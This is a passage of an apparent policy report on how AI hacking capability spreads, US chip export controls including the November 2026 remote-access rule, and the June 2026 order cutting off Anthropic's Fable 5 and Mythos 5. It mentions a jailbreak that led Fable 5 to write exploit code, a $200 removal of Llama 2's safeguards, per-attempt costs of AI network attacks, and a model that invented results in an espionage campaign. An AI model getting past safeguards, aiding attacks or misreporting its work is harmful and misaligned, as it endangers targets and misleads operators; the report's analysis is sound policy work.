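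A lead can also shrink if others gain unauthorized access to the leading developer's model. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. Such access ends when the developer finds and closes the gap, but the intruders keep what they learned. Stealing the weights would be more serious, because the thief could run the model indefinitely.

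Imitation is slower but harder to stop. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of tasks, which is cheaper than discovering how to solve the tasks from scratch. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this unproven claim and notes that Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment.

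Copying another model may be a limited way to acquire hacking skill, and The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. A closed model that refuses to write exploits leaves few examples to copy, so a developer that relied on its answers might gain general programming skill but little hacking skill. The private evaluation in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* is evidence against this hypothesis. It found that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real vulnerabilities that the evaluators had discovered and never published. A developer can surpass the model it copies by adding its own training, and Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work.

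Chinese companies are also building complete systems for finding flaws. The security company 360 has one called Tulongfeng, and Zhipu worked on GLM-5.3 with two universities and several security firms. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that this group confirmed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos 5. These are a seller's claims, like Anthropic's in April. But if AISLE is right about how much the surrounding system matters, a Chinese company with a good system could find flaws that a slightly better model, badly used, would miss.

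### Falling costs and the leader's advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities can spread quickly while the same developers stay ahead. As chips become cheaper and training methods improve, the cost of training a model to a given standard falls. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can afford to reach that standard, and a performance effect, in which the leaders can train a better model on the same budget.

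Suppose a model with a certain hacking skill costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every year. After two years, a developer with $25 million can train one. A leader that still spends $100 million can do four times as much effective training as the smaller developer, and probably gets a model with skills the smaller developer's model lacks. Each capability therefore spreads, but the largest spenders keep getting new ones first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments will get some warning of dangerous capabilities and should use it to prepare for their spread.

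Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage itself will shrink. Their "meek" models are those with a limited training budget. Researchers have found that a model's error falls with the effective computing power C used to train it roughly as

error = E + a × C^(−b),

where E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and a and b are positive constants. If the small developer has C and the leader has k times as much, the gap between their errors is

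a × C^(−b) × (1 − k^(−b)).

As effective computing power C grows, the gap shrinks towards zero, even if the leader always has k times more. If b is 0.1, an illustrative value, the gap halves when both developers' effective computing power rises a thousandfold.

The argument is about prediction error, though, and a small difference in error can determine whether a model only crashes a browser or takes control of it. A defender whose model finds 98 percent of the flaws in its software is also still exposed if an attacker's model finds one of the rest. A small remaining lead might therefore be very useful to a state attacking a careful target. It matters less against a hospital that has not updated its computers, which is in danger even from a model well below the frontier.

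Even when two sides have equally capable models, the one that can spend more can search more code. Open-weight models have an advantage here because they cost less to run. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro also got less far. Defenders benefit too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

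### Being first and using it widely

The lead discussed so far is having the best model, but states have often gained more from using a technology well than from having it first. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Ding, 2024) compares three industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that rose had spread a general-purpose technology, such as machine tools or electricity, through their whole economies. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine production in many industries. Ding expects a similarly broad base of skills to matter for artificial intelligence.

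Horowitz (2010) concludes in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far the armed forces have to reorganise. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies got more out of them, partly because they reorganised around them. Innovations that need little money and little reorganisation spread fast, so the first user's advantage soon disappears.

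Neither author writes about Mythos Preview, and their cases unfolded over decades, whereas a crisis over a cutoff might last weeks. But Horowitz's two conditions help explain who can use a hacking model quickly. Running one is cheap, and a criminal group has few procedures to change, while a hospital must find staff to check reports, test repairs and restart machines that patients depend on.

The diffusion of hacking capability can weaken or strengthen a leading state, depending on who gets it. The American lead shrinks when American capability reaches rivals. But when hospitals and water companies in the United States use that capability to repair their systems, the country becomes harder to attack, regardless of what capability rivals have. A rule that keeps a model from foreigners may also slow this defensive use at home.

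Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, finds the same confusion in American debate. Evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet officials and commentators worry that China is winning, citing its electricity, engineers or wide use of AI. Qian argues that these advantages will not soon give China a lead at the frontier, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. The lead needed for leverage depends on what others could do during the months they are behind.

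### A lead against the time to patch

AISI calls those months preparation time, in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can repair software before similar models circulate without safeguards. Governments drew the same lesson from the jumps of April 2026 and issued warnings, including one in June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

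In this invented example, defenders get a new closed model on day 0, and an open-weight model of equal skill appears on day 150. From then on, attackers without special access can turn a published patch into an exploit in two days, which was Epoch's limit for GLM-5.3. One flaw is patched on day 65 and another on day 200. The table shows how many days three organisations that install patches at different speeds are exposed to these attackers, and what would change if the lead lasted 210 days.

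| Time to install a patch | Patch on day 65, lead of 150 days | Patch on day 65, lead of 210 days | Patch on day 200, lead of 150 days | Patch on day 200, lead of 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 |
| 180 days | 93 | 33 | 178 | 168 |

With the shorter lead, attackers have an exploit for the first flaw from day 152, so the slow organisation is exposed for 93 days before it installs the patch on day 245. Either two more months of lead or installing the patch two months sooner would cut that to 33 days. For the later flaw, the longer lead saves the slow organisation only ten days of exposure, while faster installation would help as much as before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The example assumes that attackers never get the closed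 model. If a hostile state has a closed model of its own, the lead gives no protection against that state.

Events since August give a rough idea of what happens when a lead runs out. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had visibly changed. He became less confident after a run of critical disclosures that some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view that an openly released Mythos would have caused more incidents but no disaster. Two months of public reports cannot settle the question, especially since victims and attackers both have reasons to stay silent.

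A temporary lead gives its holder less leverage because it limits what a customer loses by being cut off. Suppose a bank loses $2 million for every month in which it has nothing as good as the closed model. If an equal open-weight model arrives after five months, refusing the holder's demand costs the bank at most $10 million. If the developer keeps releasing better models and the substitute always trails by five months, the loss continues indefinitely, but the monthly amount then reflects only the gap between two capable models and may be much smaller. The slow organisation in the table has even less reason to concede, because it would hardly have used the head start.

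## What control of computing power adds

A lead of only a few months limits what its holder can demand. A state might lengthen the lead by controlling compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Most compute comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

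### Why chips are easier to control than software

A government that wants to keep a published algorithm from a rival has to stop people copying it, which the United States failed to do with encryption. Chips are physical goods, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control them more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people.

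Large collections of chips are hard to hide. An AI supercomputer contains tens of thousands of them, uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and can fill a building the size of several football fields. Owners can refuse access, since anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, so they can write a numerical limit into law. Few companies supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of the AI chips used in data centres. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 percent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. ASML needed decades and billions of dollars to develop them, so a new supplier cannot appear quickly.

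Detection is limited because a satellite image may show a data centre but not whether it is training a model or processing payrolls. The seller also loses control of chips once they are delivered. An export ban stops new chips from arriving but leaves the old ones running, so the buyer falls behind gradually, whereas the customer of a closed model can lose access at once. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. If that pace continued, a country with just enough chips to train a frontier model when a ban began would, two years later, have a sixteenth of what it needed.

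Chips could be built to give the seller some control over them after the sale. They would carry a digital licence that a regulator renews remotely, and would slow down or stop if it expired. Sastry and colleagues think such a mechanism may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because an intruder could use it to disable computers that other people depend on.

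### Who has the compute

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the compute used to develop and run frontier systems. They take the estimate from the *Sovereign AI Index*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published in April 2026. They do not define control where they give the figure, and the definition could change the result. For example, a data centre in Malaysia owned by an American company would count as Malaysian by location but American by ownership.

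The combined share also overstates what either government can do alone. Because the two are rivals, a country that Washington refuses can, at least in principle, ask Beijing. The United States has a stronger position further up the supply chain. TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, but American export law also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, notes that this provision still applies worldwide.

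### Building a model and running it

Computing power determines who can train a frontier model and how much work the model can do once trained, including how many programs it can search for flaws at once. Most AI computing is used to run trained models. Google attributed 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to running models, and Amazon's cloud business put the share of its own workload at 90 percent.

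Running one copy of a model takes few chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the model fills the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues use, about $5.60 an hour per H100, those chips would cost about $1.7 million a year. A government or a large bank could afford that as insurance against losing access to a closed model, although serving many users would take more chips.

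Using more compute to run a model also raises its chance of completing a given task. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in the tests it uses to estimate how long a hacking task they can complete. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute cannot make the estimate.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost only about £65, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The table shows what a campaign would cost at that price and at two newer prices that AISI has published.

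| Basis for the price | One attempt | 10,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre, March 2026 | £65 | £650,000 | £6.5 million |
| GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones | $46 | $460,000 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy (median run) | $168 | $1.68 million | $16.8 million |

For comparison, the London defence institute RUSI says that an exploit for an unknown browser flaw can cost between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars. An attacker could therefore try to break into 10,000 company networks for roughly the price of one such exploit.

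A successful break-in would cost more than a single attempt. None of the public models behind the £65 figure completed the whole attack, and the best got a little over halfway. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded against real organisations, a rate assumed only for illustration, each success would cost £6,500. The Centre also found that current models generate a lot of noticeable activity in a network and are fairly easy to detect.

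Even with extra chips, hacking operations are still limited by their need for people. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's own model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the model invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them.

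### The rule of November 2026

The American rule governs who can use chips, wherever the chips are. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced ones, but they appeared able to rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing time to China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had barred exports "for an entity" based in China without saying whether renting counted. BIS (2026) says the new rule will stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

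Under the main provision, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows, or has reason to know, that the centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country on an American list that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea.

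Total processing performance is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance is 15,840, and a total of 12 million is equivalent to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from the news site TechCrunch, of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

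Linked data centres that share their work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across sites. The rule also covers a data centre that rents to a company elsewhere if that company trains models for a Chinese firm or supplies models to one. If the data centre will not say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the operator later rents them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

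A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a higher risk that they will end up in China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips going to the United Arab Emirates now need licences, with an exception for approved parties.

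The same rule formally ended the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the departing Biden administration, had created worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with limits that depended on a country's tier, and a new control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The control on model weights is now gone, but restrictions on particular countries and uses remain.

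Courts could still narrow the new controls. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise cloud companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. It now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals of computing capacity.

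### Training takes years, a campaign takes weeks

The threshold limits training much more tightly than hacking. Sastry and colleagues assume that chips in a training run achieve about 30 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, 750 H100s would need about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations, the size above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. Training runs for frontier models have probably exceeded that size since then.

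Suppose instead that a Chinese company has a model that costs $168 per run, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and that all of this goes to renting H100s at $5.60 an hour. Each run then takes 30 chip-hours, so 750 chips can finish 10,000 runs in about 17 days. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI's price presumably includes a profit and chip rents have changed since 2024. But it would have to be off by a factor of hundreds to be close to the figure for training.

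Hacking work is also easier to divide than training. The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but a search of thousands of programs can be split into separate jobs. A company could rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at every one. It would need to choose centres that mostly serve other customers because, as Holland & Knight explain, BIS interprets its older control as covering data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. The rule therefore only loosely limits the scale of a campaign by a state that already has a good model.

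### Ways round the controls

Better training methods and cheaper chips weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If the compute needed to reach a given standard halved every year, a developer that started three years from now could finish the 14-year training run in less than two years. The largest spenders would probably still reach each new capability first, as Pilz and colleagues argue. Chip controls also do nothing about models that anyone can already download. With one chip and $200, researchers removed most of the safeguards from the open-weight model Llama 2 Chat by training it further.

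Smuggling is a smaller threat to controls on training models than to controls on running them. A developer that wanted to train a frontier model on smuggled chips would need tens of thousands of them in one place, with enough power to run them. A few hundred chips would be enough for the campaign above, and customs officers could easily miss that many.

Chinese chips are harder to assess because the evidence in Sastry and colleagues dates from 2023, when Huawei sold phones with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Some commentators concluded that American controls were speeding up China's independence in chipmaking. Others answered that China had begun working towards it long before the controls began in 2022. Developers can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this uses more electricity.

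Almost four years after the controls began, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in hacking. The controls did not stop Chinese developers from getting close to the frontier. The controls may have kept those developers from taking the lead, as Qian argues, but the lag could also have other causes, such as less experience.

The last objection is that refusing to sell chips gives the buyer a reason to build its own supply chain. Some critics in 2022 and 2023 argued that Washington had acted too early and should have kept China dependent. American policy has since moved partly in their direction. In January 2026, BIS (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips rated below 21,000 units, such as the H200, to China, and began judging applications case by case if they met certain conditions. China can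 also retaliate, and it responded to the early controls by restricting exports of raw materials that chipmakers need.

### Chips as a bargaining tool

Control of computing power most strongly supports the premise that holders can exclude others, provided that what they withhold is the means to train a frontier model. It also supports the premise that few actors have the capability, since few can assemble enough chips. It gives less support to the premise that the excluded cannot replace what they lose. A government that loses access to Claude can run Kimi K3 on a few dozen chips. To prevent that, Washington would have to deny that government even a tiny chip order or persuade every cloud company to turn it away.

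The November rule is the clearest case so far of a holder of computing power making supply depend on how other governments behave. Legal 500 reports that when BIS decides on licences for the five added countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. The Malaysian government therefore knows what Washington wants and what may happen if it doesn't comply, whereas those excluded by the June order on Anthropic's models knew neither.

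Other countries show early signs of giving way, but these are hard to interpret. The Vanguard USA reported that, the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The timing suggests Malaysia was trying to satisfy Washington, but it may have had its own reasons, such as strain on its electricity grid. Pressure also works in the other direction. With the diffusion rule, Washington claimed authority over chip sales to most of the world, but it dropped the plan within four months when its own companies and allies objected.

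The American demand on Malaysia concerns the chips themselves. Malaysia can meet it by inspecting data centres, a small burden compared with losing an industry. A demand to drop a tax or change a vote at the United Nations would require a larger concession and give other buyers a stronger reason to look for Chinese suppliers. BIS's published criteria for the five countries include no such demand.

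## The United States order of June 2026 that cut off access

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two finished models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The order lasted 18 days. It went further than chip controls, which limit what others can build, and was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. The case is therefore the best evidence available on whether the power to cut people off gives leverage over them.

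### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 that Friday afternoon. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), quotes the main instruction. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

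The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The same day, the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

### What set it off

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what had made the danger urgent, and several explanations have since circulated.

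Anthropic points to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same problems, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get from other models, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

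*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. An official gave Axios a similar account (*Scoop*, 2026), adding that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

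Mint's *Trump administration clears Anthropic to roll out Claude Mythos 5* reports another trigger. Officials had reportedly learned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company that they believed had ties to China. The US National Security Agency had separately raised concerns about jailbreaks.

These explanations could all be true, but they call for different remedies. A better filter stops a jailbreak but not an untrustworthy customer who already has the version with few safeguards. The dispute ended with Anthropic adding a new filter to Fable 5 and the government drawing up a list of approved customers for Mythos 5, which suggests that both concerns mattered.

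### How access came back

Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mint cites a Reuters report that more than 100 companies and institutions would gain access. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

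Accounts differ on what happened to Mythos 5 next. Some press reports say the government lifted its restrictions on both models, while Woodward and Rogoyski describe only Fable 5 as returning to users abroad. Two statements from 30 June explain the difference. In a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export "the Mythos or Fable models". But Anthropic wrote that it had restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. It gave no date for doing so.

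| Date | What the government did | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Nothing | Public release | Release to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Required a licence for every foreigner | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations | Still off | Returning to listed American organisations |
| 30 June | Ended the licence requirement for both models | Back worldwide on 1 July | Back for some American organisations, foreign partners still waiting |

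The legal ban on both models therefore ended on 30 June, but foreign members of Glasswing still had no access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the government discussed who should have it. A foreign bank in that position had no rule to consult or decision to appeal.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. The bureau had used such letters to block chip sales to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although the order covered citizens of every country except the United States. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.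 An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power.

The legal dispute is about whether someone who sends a question to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the model's weights the clearest candidate for what the government might be controlling, because they are the technology itself. But users of a closed model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem.

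The government could also try to control the model's answers. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count as an export. This theory could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

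The order applied to all foreign use of the model. American rules have not traditionally treated foreign use of software running on American servers as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this.

The Harvard essay is more sceptical than Rozenshtein. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and someone using Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The government could answer that access gradually gives away the technology, because rivals can distil a model. The essay points to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules expressly exclude it from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

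No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The department could therefore use the same legal theory again.

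The doubts about the law did little to help Anthropic. It thought the order was wrong but obeyed within hours, because disobeying risked criminal penalties and a lawsuit would probably have outlasted the shutdown. Those doubts might matter more in a dispute that lasts for years, as the one over rented chips may.

### What users lost

Everyone lost Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic wrote that it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Approved American organisations could start regaining access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. The Next Web (2026) reports that roughly 200 firms had Mythos through Glasswing, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, but only the few that had received Mythos 5 can have lost it. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that some Glasswing members also kept the older Mythos Preview.

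Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and usually had no claim under their contracts because the law required the withdrawal. Legion told the court that the order threatened its existence. Axios reports that allies' cyber capabilities suffered. None of these accounts quantifies the harm or links a break-in to the shutdown.

Defenders probably lost little. The models had been available for three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them. Fable 5 already refused most hacking-related requests and passed them to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. Only the few partners with Mythos 5 lost a tool much more useful for security work than the alternatives, and some of them could fall back on Mythos Preview.

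An 18-day cutoff is a weak threat. The hypothetical bank that loses $2 million for every month without the best closed model would lose at most $1.2 million, and less if it used a substitute. But on 12 June nobody knew how long the shutdown would last. If the bank saw a 90 percent chance of it ending after 18 days and a 10 percent chance of it lasting five months, until an equal open-weight model appeared, its expected loss would be about $2.1 million. People fear an open-ended order more than its eventual length justifies, although an official reduced that effect by telling Axios that the lockdown might last a few weeks.

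### Who gave way

By this report's definition, the order did not exert leverage over the foreign users it excluded, because there is no sign that Washington asked them for anything. No account of the order mentions a request for a tax, a trade concession or a vote, and no foreign government is known to have changed a policy to get the models back. Foreign leaders criticised the order. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly warned other leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) that it showed the dangers of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*.

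The order did give the government leverage over Anthropic. The company had refused a request to pause the release before 12 June, but afterwards its staff met officials almost every day. The government wanted assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States, according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to detect and address security risks when he lifted the controls, the German broadcaster DW reports.

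The formula for yielding fits this change of course. Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a long ban on its two best models would have cost it a great deal. The concessions cost less, partly because they extended work it already did with the government. Its earlier refusal also makes sense if it saw little risk in refusing. The government had never used this power on a model, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Sacks and the official who spoke to Axios both described a request, and neither is reported as saying that anyone warned Anthropic of export controls, so it may not have considered that risk when it refused.

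Anthropic did not dispute that the government should have such a power. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models after independent testing, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic objected that the letter came with no published standard and only spoken evidence.

The order also hurt the United States. American users lost access to the models too, and within two weeks the government faced complaints from security experts, foreign leaders and a customer in court. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress told Lutnick that the order raised important questions for American AI as a whole. Officials attribute the reversal to Anthropic's improvements, and it is unclear whether the complaints made it come sooner. Governments thinking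 about a future cutoff now know that Washington will act without notice, which makes a threat more believable. They also know that it restored general access within three weeks the first time, which makes a threat less frightening.

The order was also poorly suited to pressuring any one country, because it shut out the whole world, including Americans. The list of 26 June would work much better, because the secretary can add or remove organisations at any time and so could reward one government and refuse another while American firms carry on working. There is no evidence so far that Lutnick has used it this way.

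### Security measure or punishment

The best argument that the order was a security measure rests on what officials knew on 12 June. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with no obvious wish to damage it, had reported a flaw in the safeguards of a model built on the strongest hacking system then available. Nobody could be sure within a day how extensive the flaw was. Cutting off access before investigating limits the damage in the worst case, and the government restored access once Anthropic had a fix.

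The order targeted foreigners, but a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using the faulty model. The order fits better with the fear of foreign intelligence services, but it also shut out allies and Anthropic's own foreign researchers.

Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than good. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. Nvidia had been using Mythos, so some signatories had a stake in the outcome. A researcher who had read the jailbreak findings said in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* that the testers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

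Others suspect that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, adds that officials had reviewed and cleared Fable 5 before its launch.

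Later events weaken this explanation without disproving it. At officials' request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 in late June to customers the government had approved, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure for long. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic would also have had little reason to lift the restrictions on both models in less than three weeks. But Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties, not a request. The evidence that the government treated Anthropic more harshly is stronger than the evidence about its reasons.

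The motive for the order matters less to other countries than to Anthropic, because a hospital that loses its model is just as badly off whether the loss was deliberate or an accident of American politics. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that Europeans should not read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at them. The evidence supports him, since the order singled out no ally and cut off Americans too. It also supports Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that the United States has now shown it can revoke access to a frontier model by administrative order, without notice or regard to alliances.

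The Council on Foreign Relations article, by the former Defense Department official Matthew Ferren, treats the damage as self-inflicted. Ferren cites estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by three to eight months, which is the time defenders have to repair software before Chinese models catch up. Defenders who lost their best tool in the 18-day shutdown lost between 8 and 20 percent of that time. He also expects the order to make it harder to persuade allies to choose American models over Chinese ones. A 2026 publication from the Peterson Institute, an economic research institute in Washington, raises the same worry in its title, *Fable of the Mythos Saga: Ad Hoc US AI Model Controls Could Help China*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Peterson publication for the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

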